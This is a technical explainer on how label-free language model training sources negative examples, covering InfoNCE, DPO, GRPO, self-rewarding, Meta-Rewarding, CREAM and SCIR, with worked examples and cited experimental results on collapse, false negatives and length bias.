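# Sourcing Negative Examples for Training Language Models Without Labels

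## What a negative example does in training

In language model training, a negative example (or negative) is a text whose probability or score is lowered, either alone or relative to a better text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The simplest kind of training uses only positive examples. Developers collect good text and raise its probability, but this does not specify how the remaining probability is spread over everything the model should not write. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) attributes the growing use of negatives to this gap.

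Training on negative examples requires a way to determine which texts are bad. Usually a person compares two responses, or a program checks them against an answer key. Both cost money, and for the hardest problems neither may be available. Label-free training uses no human judgement or answer key to determine which outputs are right for the training prompts. A label-free method may still start from a model trained on labelled data, or use a small labelled set to decide when to stop. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The judge is whatever determines which response is worse. In label-free training, it is often the same model, prompted to grade responses.

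### The constant answer

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer consistently. She asks it each question in two wordings and gives a reward of 1 when the answers match and 0 when they differ, which requires no labels. A model that knows the answers earns the full reward, but so does one that says "Yes" to everything, and always replying "Yes" is much easier to learn because the reply does not depend on the question.

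Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran into this problem in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. Their model, MedGemma-4B, answers yes/no questions about medical images, and on 158 questions about chest X-rays it changed its answer under rewording 14.6% of the time. They first trained it with a loss that measured only the distance between its yes/no probabilities under the two wordings. The model became almost perfectly consistent by answering "Yes" to every question whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they added a second term that rewarded the correct answer, changed answers fell to 4.4%, with accuracy at 82.3% against 84.2% before training. This remedy used labels, as does *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), which combines a reward for agreement across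 paraphrases with a reward for matching the known answer.

The problem also occurs without paraphrases. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that agreed with the most common final answer. They point out that an optimal policy under this reward gives the same response to every input. When they trained on one large problem set, accuracy on separate tests rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward for agreement jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same template answer. Stopping early avoids this, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small validation set with true answers to decide when to stop, which means using some labels.

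### How contrast makes the constant answer expensive

Researchers in self-supervised learning, which trains networks on unlabelled data, have long dealt with the same collapse. Their networks turn each input into a vector, called its representation, and the easiest solution is to give every input the same vector. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes how contrastive methods prevent this by pushing apart the representations of unrelated inputs. For each input, called the anchor, the developer supplies a positive that should resemble it and multiple negatives that should not.

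The standard loss for this is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. In the form that *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) uses, up to a constant, the loss for one anchor with $k$ negatives is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\big[(s_j - s_+)/\tau\big]\Big)$$

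Here $s_+$ is the anchor's similarity to its positive, $s_j$ is its similarity to negative $j$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. A smaller $\tau$ makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity. The loss is low when the positive resembles the anchor more than any negative does.

In the example of the two wordings, one wording is the anchor, the other is the positive, and different questions are the negatives. If a network gives every input the same vector, all the similarities are equal, every exponential is 1, and the loss is $\log(1+k)$. With seven negatives this is $\log 8$, about 2.08, the same as for a random guess among eight candidates. If the developer removes the negatives and keeps only a term that draws anchor and positive together, the constant network becomes a perfect solution again.

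The choice of negatives matters a good deal. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on speech, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from its representations. Accuracy was 64.6% with negatives from mixed speakers, but fell to 57.3% when they excluded negatives from the anchor's own recording. With the same exclusion but negatives from the same speaker, accuracy was 64.6%. This is plausibly because a network can reject another speaker by voice alone, without learning anything about the sounds. A negative in the same voice is a hard negative. For language models, the term means a wrong response that closely resembles a right one, or one to which the model assigns high probability.

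A false negative is a correct or good response that training uses as a negative. In image training, the equivalent is a pair of photographs of two different dogs, which the procedure treats as unrelated because they are different files. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes two harms. The network learns to discard the features the dogs share, which it should represent. Learning also slows, because the loss pulls the representations of a dog's head and fur together while pushing the head away from similar fur in the other photograph. Removing two suspected false negatives per anchor, out of 8,190 negatives, raised classification accuracy by up to one percentage point.

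Even a few false negatives can matter because the push on negative $j$ is proportional to $\exp[(s_j - s_+)/\tau]$, which grows steeply with similarity. With $\tau = 0.1$, a positive with similarity 0.8, one false negative at 0.7 and six unrelated inputs at 0.1, the false negative receives more than 98% of the total push on the negatives. The loss does not distinguish it from a hard negative with the same similarity, for which the same push would be useful. Without labels, Huynh and colleagues could identify false negatives with only about 40% accuracy.

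### Chosen and rejected responses

Contrastive learning arranges representations by similarity. The language-model methods that Tuan and Wang compare instead change the model's output distribution directly, based on whether a response is right for its prompt. In these methods, the negative example is usually another response to the same prompt rather than something that belongs to a different prompt.

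The most direct arrangement is a preference pair: a prompt with a better response, the chosen one, and a worse response, the rejected one, which is the negative. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, trains on such pairs with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\hat r_w = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)]$, and $\hat r_l$ is the same expression with $y_l$ in place of $y_w$. The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response is $y_l$ (the loser). $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$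 turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training ties the policy to the reference; Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.

The loss comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older procedure that fits a reward $r(x,y)$ to human comparisons and then searches for the policy that earns the most reward without moving far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the prompt-only term cancels in the difference, and the developer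 can train on the pairs without a separate reward model.

The quantities $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ in the loss have this same form, so they act as implicit rewards for the chosen and the rejected response. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the term in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is large when the policy's implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the policy gets the order right.

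For example, the reference model might give the chosen response a natural log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −18, and $\beta$ might be 0.1.

| State of the policy | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 | 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −19 | −23 | 0.1, −0.5 | 0.437 | 0.35 |
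| Both down | −22 | −26 | −0.2, −0.8 | 0.437 | 0.35 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both rewards are zero and the weight is one half, even though the rejected response is more likely under the model. The remaining rows have the same loss as one another, but in the last row the chosen response is about seven times less likely than it was before training. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a policy can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely.

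Suppose the judge had swapped the labels on this pair, so that the rejected response was really the good one. With the policy as in the second row, the weight on the swapped pair is 0.65 instead of 0.35. A false negative that the policy has come to favour therefore gets nearly twice the weight of a correctly labelled pair with the same gap. This happens because the weighting assumes the labels are right and gives more weight to pairs where the policy disagrees with them.

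The DPO loss does not depend on where the preference labels came from. Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as a way to learn from human preferences, but in their experiment on film reviews, a sentiment classifier ranked four completions for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. A different judge, including the policy itself, could rank the completions instead.

### Penalising a text directly

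A developer can also penalise unwanted text without comparing it with a particular better response. The usual method is the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an unwanted token. One of its first uses was to reduce repetition. Tuan and Wang note that the negatives in that case were words that had already appeared in the text. A simple rule identified them without an annotator.

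Direct penalties can damage the model, though. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one without DPO's weighting. On summarisation, the model ended up writing the word "when" over and over. They blame the unconstrained minimisation. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training can go on lowering it long after the model has in practice stopped producing the text.

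### Negatives relative to a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs no prepared pairs. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), a reward function scores them, and response $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

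where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. Further terms limit the size of each step and hold the policy near a reference model. Every response below the group's mean is thus in effect a negative, even a fairly good one in a group of better ones.

If three of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and five earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure has one of −0.77. If seven succeed and one fails, the failure has an advantage of −2.65. Such a large penalty is reasonable when the reward comes from an answer key. But a fallible judge may fail the only correct response in the group, which then receives the largest penalty.

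In the basic version, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a wrong solution loses probability on its sound steps as well as on its mistake. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that this can also affect the correct responses. Compared with training without negatives, including them made the correct responses gain less likelihood or even lose it on some questions, but gain more on others.

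When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), with 16 responses per question, nearly 45% of groups contained only wrong answers early in training, and about 35% still did at the end. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that one existing method discards groups with equal rewards. *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (2025) instead contrasts the failures with a known correct solution, which reintroduces the need for an answer key.

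Uniform groups also bring back the problem of the constant answer. If the reward is agreement with the majority, a policy that always gives the same answer earns 1 for every response, so there are no negatives and the reward no longer changes the policy. InfoNCE penalizes the constant solution because its negatives come from other inputs, but negatives drawn from the same prompt do not. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with GRPO and majority votes. The model improved at first, but after 500 steps it converged towards a single output. Models with extra mathematical pre-training improved under the same kind of reward, so the method can lead to collapse but does not always do so.

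### Where the text comes from and who judges it

GRPO uses on-policy negatives, which are sampled from the current version of the model under training. DPO pairs usually come from the reference model before training begins, and they gradually go out of date because the policy may already have stopped making the old mistakes and started making new ones. *DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that fresh samples work better. Training on correct answers from the current policy did about as well at first as training on correct answers from the initial model, and clearly better later. That comparison used only positives, so it is indirect evidence for using fresh negatives.

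On-policy sampling produces text but does not determine whether it is wrong. If the policy also judges its own samples, an error may pass because the model has the same blind spot when judging as when writing. In its review of work on label-free reinforcement learning, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists three problems: collapse, reinforcement of the model's own preferences, and loss of the correct answer when the consensus is wrong.

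Anyone who builds or assesses a set of negatives therefore has two questions to settle: where does the text of the negative come from, and who or what decides that it is worse? There are five main answers that do not rely on a human label for each pair:

- The model's own scores: the policy writes several responses, grades them itself, and the one with the lowest grade becomes the negative.
- The age or size of the source model: an older or smaller model writes the negative, and the developer assumes that its response is worse because the model is weaker.
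- Deliberate corruption: a person, a program or a model damages a good response, and the known damage is the reason to count the result as worse.
- Negation: the developer pairs a statement with its opposite, or a question answered "Yes" with the same question answered "No", so that at most one of the two can be right, although something must still determine which.
- Votes: the policy answers the same question many times, and the answers that disagree with the most common one become the negatives.

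## Letting the model score its own responses

A model that can answer a question can usually also grade answers to it, so the developer doesn't have to pay people to compare responses. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) turned this idea into a repeated training procedure. Later methods keep the procedure but change how the model scores responses, which two responses are paired, or how strongly the policy learns from each pair.

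### One round of self-rewarding

1. A language model reads a few example instructions and writes new prompts in the same style.
2. The policy samples several responses to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues used four.
3. The same policy grades each response. It receives the prompt, the response and a scoring rubric, writes a short justification and ends with a score out of 5. Scores vary from run to run, so Yuan and colleagues had it grade each response three times and took the average.
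4. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. If the two averages are equal, the developer drops the pair.
5. The developer trains the policy on the pairs with DPO and starts again with the new model.

The rubric awards one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, usefully answering its basic elements, being clear and well organised in the style of an AI assistant, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. None of the five criteria covers factual correctness, so a fluent wrong answer can score well.

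The procedure needs no human judgement on the new pairs, but it needs labelled data to start. Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses that annotators had ranked highest. They added 1,630 grading examples, made by having a model grade responses that people had already ranked and keeping the gradings that matched the human order. They also used two outside models, Llama 2-Chat 70B to write the new prompts and Claude 2 to compare versions of the policy on 253 validation prompts to help decide when to stop training.

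After this preparation they ran two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares the model's response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after the first round and 20.44% after the second. The negatives seem to matter here, because adding only the model's high-scoring responses as positive examples did not help.

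The model also became slightly better at judging responses. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs, although the new training data contained no grading examples. But that test used responses written by people, while in training the model must compare four samples from one model, which are probably closer in quality.

Two other results make the gains less impressive. The average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses tend to receive higher quality ratings. Win rates also did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning, which they take to mean that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

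Later experiments with smaller models were less successful. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to Mistral-7B. The model's length-controlled win rate, a version of the AlpacaEval score that corrects for the advantage of long responses, was 10.65% at the start, 12.58% after one round and 10.74% after three.

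### One prompt with four responses

Suppose the prompt is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and the policy writes four responses, which it then grades three times each.

| Response | Grades | Average | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | 2,100 |
| B | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 | 1,300 |
| C | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | 1,900 |
| D | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 400 |

D has the lowest average, so it becomes the rejected response. A and B tie for the highest, and the basic rule does not break the tie. If the developer picks A, the chosen response is more than five times as long as the rejected one. One such pair does little harm, but if the judge tends to score long responses higher, thousands of similar pairs will train the policy to write longer responses.

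If all four responses had averaged 4.00, the prompt would have produced no pair. This is one reason to average several gradings, because equal scores would be much more common with a single whole-number grade for each response.

### Keeping length out of the pairs

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, use length to choose between responses with similar scores. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number that the developer sets. The top tier contains every response with a score of at least

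$$(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$$

and the bottom tier contains every response with a score of at most

$$(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}.$$

The shortest response in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. With $\rho = 0$ this reduces to the basic rule, apart from ties. $\rho$ should stay below 0.5, because above that the two tiers overlap.

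In the example, $\rho = 0.1$ puts A and B in the top tier and only D in the bottom one. B is chosen over A based on length, and D remains the negative. With $\rho = 0.3$, the bottom tier extends up to 2.80 and also includes C. C becomes the negative because it is longer than D, even though its score is higher. The chosen response is now 600 characters shorter than the rejected one. However, D, the response with the worst score, is no longer used in training.

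Wu and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they first trained on the human-derived grading examples from Yuan and colleagues. In each of four rounds, they used 5,000 prompts and sampled seven responses per prompt and eleven gradings per response. This required up to 77 gradings for one pair, or about 385,000 per round. The average response length stayed near 2,000 characters throughout, and the length-controlled win rate reached 35.49%, compared with 22.92% for the original model.

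The choice of $\rho$ changed the fourth round as follows:

| $\rho$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |

A developer who looked only at the raw win rate would turn the length rule off. Zhou and colleagues found clearer evidence that this rate can mislead when they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with the basic rule. Its raw win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44% over three rounds, while its average response grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled rate peaked at 26.74% after the first round, then fell to 24.01%, so most of the later improvement in the raw win rate came from length.

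An outside judge may not solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues replaced the model's own grades with scores from Starling-RM-34B, a separately trained reward model, the length-controlled win rate after the first round was 24.63% instead of 27.85%. They suggest that the reward model's own bias toward longer responses may be responsible.

The method is named for a further step, in which the model judges its own judgements. For each prompt, the method selects the response whose scores varied most, and the model compares pairs of its gradings of that response to decide which follows the rubric better. The preferred and dispreferred gradings become DPO pairs that train the model as a judge. With this step added, the length-controlled win rate reached 39.44% after four rounds, about four points higher than with the length rule alone.

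Training the judge also biases it toward higher scores. After one round, the model preferred the grading with the higher score in 97.68% of comparisons, up from 63.04%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, which left little room to tell responses apart. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. The gap between the policy's best and worst responses also tends to shrink as training goes on, which makes them harder to distinguish.

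### Which low-scoring response to reject

The basic rule is to always reject the response with the lowest score. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this rule on four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Sampling more responses did not steadily improve the trained models and often made them worse.

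For each prompt, they then sampled 200 responses and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They marked seven positions: the minimum, the maximum, and the responses nearest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Pairing each position with every lower one gave 21 training sets for each model.

In most cases, the best pair used the response scored near $\mu + 2\sigma$ as the positive and the one near $\mu - 2\sigma$ as the negative. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about three points more than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Pairs with a small difference in score did much worse. When the response near $\mu + \sigma$ was the negative for the one near $\mu + 2\sigma$, the win rate was only 34.63%. Training on that pair lowers the relative probability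 of a response that is better than most of the model's output.

The reason the lowest-scoring response is a bad choice is less obvious. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also be an unusual failure, such as a broken or off-topic reply, that the policy can learn to avoid without learning much about ordinary mistakes.

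For practical use, they recommend taking the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all samples as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, however, the lowest of five averages only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, while the lowest of 200 averages about $2.7\sigma$ below. The exact distance may therefore matter less than avoiding the very lowest score.

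The rule made large samples usable. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when training used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. But an earlier published run with only five samples had reached 48.2%, so using eighty times as many samples added only 0.9 percentage points.

With four samples, the basic rule and the $\mu - 2\sigma$ rule pick the same response. None of four numbers can be more than about 1.73 standard deviations below their mean, so the lowest score is always the closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$. In the example about leaves, the mean is 3.42 and the standard deviation is 1.26, so $\mu - 2\sigma$ is about 0.9 and D's score is still the closest.

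All of these experiments used scores from an external reward model. A policy that grades itself makes more errors, which is a reason to pair responses whose scores are far apart. Wu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with Llama-3-8B's judgements after four rounds of self-rewarding, excluding ties. Agreement was 78% on pairs made of the model's highest- and lowest-scored responses out of seven, but 53% on pairs not selected for a gap in score. Picking the extremes of a small group seems to avoid many false negatives.

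### Grades, probabilities and implicit rewards

The score itself can come from somewhere other than a written grade. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, ask the model whether a response is acceptable and read off the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No". The score is

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

In one example, the model scores two short programs meant to compute Fibonacci numbers. The correct one gets 0.67. The other, which has one wrong line that returns 2 instead of 1, gets 0.35. Both could easily get the same grade on a scale out of 5.

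Garg and colleagues compared this score with the grading prompt from Yuan and colleagues on RewardBench, a set of response pairs where the better response is known. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the "Yes" score ranked 78.05% of pairs correctly and the grading prompt 17.43%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 77.71% and 49.82%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the very low figures probably come from counting ties as errors. This makes the grading prompt look worse than it would be in training, where the developer loses a tied pair but does not get a false negative from it.

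The wording of the question has a large effect on the model's accuracy. Garg and colleagues use different prompts for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When they assigned these prompts at random, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics fell from 56.24% to 21.48%. At that accuracy, most of the better responses would become negatives. A developer can avoid this by testing each wording on pairs whose better response is already known, but those pairs are labelled data.

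DPO offers another score that needs no question at all, the policy's implicit reward for each response. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, rank the responses to a prompt by

$$r_i = \log \pi_t(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the initial model. This is cheap, because each model only has to compute the probability of an existing text, and ties are rare. It does require the policy to differ from the reference, since otherwise every response scores zero. Wang and colleagues create the first difference by training on about 3,400 human-annotated examples.

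For small models, the implicit reward seems to work better than grading. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with the implicit reward, its length-controlled win rate rose from 10.66% to 14.15%, while grading left it almost unchanged. On part of RewardBench, with ties excluded, Mistral-7B's grades were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's about 60%. These are small models from 2024, and a stronger judge should do better.

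However, the implicit reward is circular, because it ranks highest the responses that earlier training has made more likely. Wang and colleagues show that this ranking has the lowest DPO loss under the current model, and they prove that alternating between labelling and training converges. But the proof only concerns the loss, so the process could converge on wrong labels. If DPO uses the same reference model as the score, the policy already ranks every pair as labelled at the start of each round, so no pair corrects it.

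Their results show that this can make a model less accurate. When they used implicit rewards to label the pairs, Llama-3's average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks rose from 80.24% before preference training to 80.99% after one round, then fell to 68.59% after five. The accuracy of Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 49.35% to 40.08% in only two rounds.

### When the ranking changes between rounds

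Wang and colleagues trace part of this decline to pairs of similar quality. If two responses are equally good, the choice of negative is arbitrary, but DPO still trains the policy to prefer one over the other. Successive versions of the model may rank such pairs differently, so CREAM measures reliability by how consistent the rankings are across versions, using five sampled responses per prompt.

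Suppose the current model ranks the four responses about leaves in the order A, B, C, D, and the previous model ranks them B, A, D, C. Four responses form six pairs. The two models agree on the order of four pairs and disagree on two. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the difference divided by the total:

$$T = \frac{4 - 2}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

CREAM converts this into a consistency rate $(T+1)/2$, which is simply the share of pairs on which the models agree, in this case 0.67. It then averages the rate over all prompts to obtain one number, $C$, for the whole round. The training loss is

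$$L_{\text{CREAM}} = C \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1-C) \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)$$

where $y^+$ is the response with the highest score and $y^-$ the one with the lowest. The last term is the DPO loss with the labels swapped.

To see the effect, let $m$ be the implicit reward of $y^+$ minus that of $y^-$. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - C$, so the loss is lowest when

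$$m = \log\frac{C}{1-C}$$

Ordinary DPO corresponds to $C = 1$, where the loss always falls as the gap widens. With $C = 0.92$ the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.44, and with $C = 0.5$ it is lowest at zero. Reducing the weight on ordinary DPO does not limit the gap, because the loss still falls as the gap widens. Wang and colleagues tried several such weights, and the best reached an average accuracy of 81.32% after two rounds, compared with 83.37% for CREAM.

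Because $C$ is one average for the whole round, CREAM treats a prompt on which both models agree completely the same as one on which they disagree. This limits how confident the policy becomes overall, but it does not identify which pairs contain false negatives.

The first round is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.39 for it and call that acceptable. But any value below 0.5 gives the swapped labels more weight than the original ones, so the loss, taken literally, trains the policy to slightly prefer the lowest-scoring response. Accuracy on Llama-3 still rose from 80.24% to 81.72% in that round, which suggests at least some of the gain did not come from learning the intended order.

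The method was much more stable than plain self-rewarding over more rounds. Llama-3 peaked at 83.65% after three rounds and was still at 82.73% after five. The prompts came partly from the training sets of the same benchmarks, without the answers, which somewhat favours all the methods.

Consistency was a weaker substitute for outside information when the model was weak. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained with an external reward model and known answers from the benchmarks. After two rounds, CREAM scored slightly higher than this method on Llama-3 (83.37% against 82.12%) but much lower on Llama-2 (50.51% against 59.35%).

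### When two scores from one model disagree

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of getting a preference from the same model, the grading prompt and the implicit reward. On Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, and further training hardly changed this. Random grades would disagree with any other score about half the time, so this fits the finding that Mistral-7B's grades were no better than chance.

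Their method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), trains the two scores to agree and applies DPO only to pairs where they agree. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $P$ be the probability that $y_1$ is better according to the implicit reward, $\sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)$. Let $Q$ be the probability that the model picks $y_1$ as better when prompted to compare the two. Zhou and colleagues average $Q$ over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the responses, which reduces the effect of wording and position.

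The consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{1}[P > \kappa]\,\big(D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \bar P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q > \kappa]\,\big(D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar Q) + H(P)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the two responses are equally likely to be better. The bar marks a value that training treats as fixed. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the more likely of the two outcomes has a probability above the threshold $\kappa$, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The full loss for a pair is

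$$L_{\text{SCIR}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{both scores prefer the same response}] \cdot L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose the comparison prompt gives B a probability of 0.80 of being better than C, and the implicit reward gives it 0.60. Both scores rank B higher, so C becomes the negative and DPO trains on the pair. Only the comparison prompt is above the threshold, so the consistency loss also pulls the implicit reward towards 0.80. If the implicit reward had given B only 0.40, DPO would skip the pair, but the consistency loss would still pull the implicit reward upwards. In both cases, the loss moves the less confident score towards the more confident one, even if the more confident one is wrong.

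The entropy terms are there to prevent another version of the constant answer, in which both scores agree perfectly by giving every pair a probability of 0.5. The scores could still agree on a bad rule, such as always preferring the longer response. To counter this, Zhou and colleagues start subtracting a penalty proportional to length from the model's preference scores in the second or third round.

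They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with 4,000 prompts each. SCIR formed its pairs from two random responses out of four, instead of the highest and lowest. The starting model had already learned from 5,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, a further instruction dataset called LIMA, and 2,000 examples of judging. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Source of the labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length |
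|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading prompt | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% | 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% | 1,390 |
| External reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% | 1,291 |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% | 1,941 |

SCIR did better than the external reward model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the external model having learned from other models' responses. But SCIR's responses doubled in length despite the penalty, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at about 36%. As in the original experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the model became better at writing responses that GPT-4 prefers, but not at mathematics.

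Zhou and colleagues also repeated the third round with parts of the method removed. Without the consistency loss the win rate was 22.69%, and without pair selection it was 22.43%. Both are well above the 18.49% at the start of that round, so either part alone provides most of the gain.

On RewardBench, pairs were labelled correctly more often when both scores agreed than when either score was used alone. Agreement is therefore a useful filter for developers, although it discards about half the pairs at first. It cannot remove errors that both scores share, and there may be many of these because both scores come from the same model. For example, both may favour the model's own way of writing.

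## Taking the worse answer from an older or weaker model

In self-rewarding, both responses in a pair come from the current policy, so as the policy improves, its worst responses improve along with its best. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured this over four rounds of training Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o-mini to score every pair so that changes in the model's own judging could not affect the result. The gap between the chosen and rejected scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar.

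Developers can take the negative example from a model they already know is weaker, such as an earlier version of the policy or a smaller model from the same family. In its simplest form, this method needs no judge, but a model that is weaker on average can still write the better response to a particular prompt.

### What a shrinking gap does to the gradient

Wang and colleagues argue that self-rewarding stalls because the DPO gradient vanishes. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, their theorem bounds the part of the gradient that sets its direction:

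$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $C$ is a finite constant that depends on the pair. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the representation. It then cannot change by more than its fastest rate of change between the two representations, times the distance between them. The proof also assumes that each response corresponds to exactly one representation and the reverse, and it ignores the fact that this correspondence changes as $\theta$ changes. These are strong assumptions for text, which is discrete.

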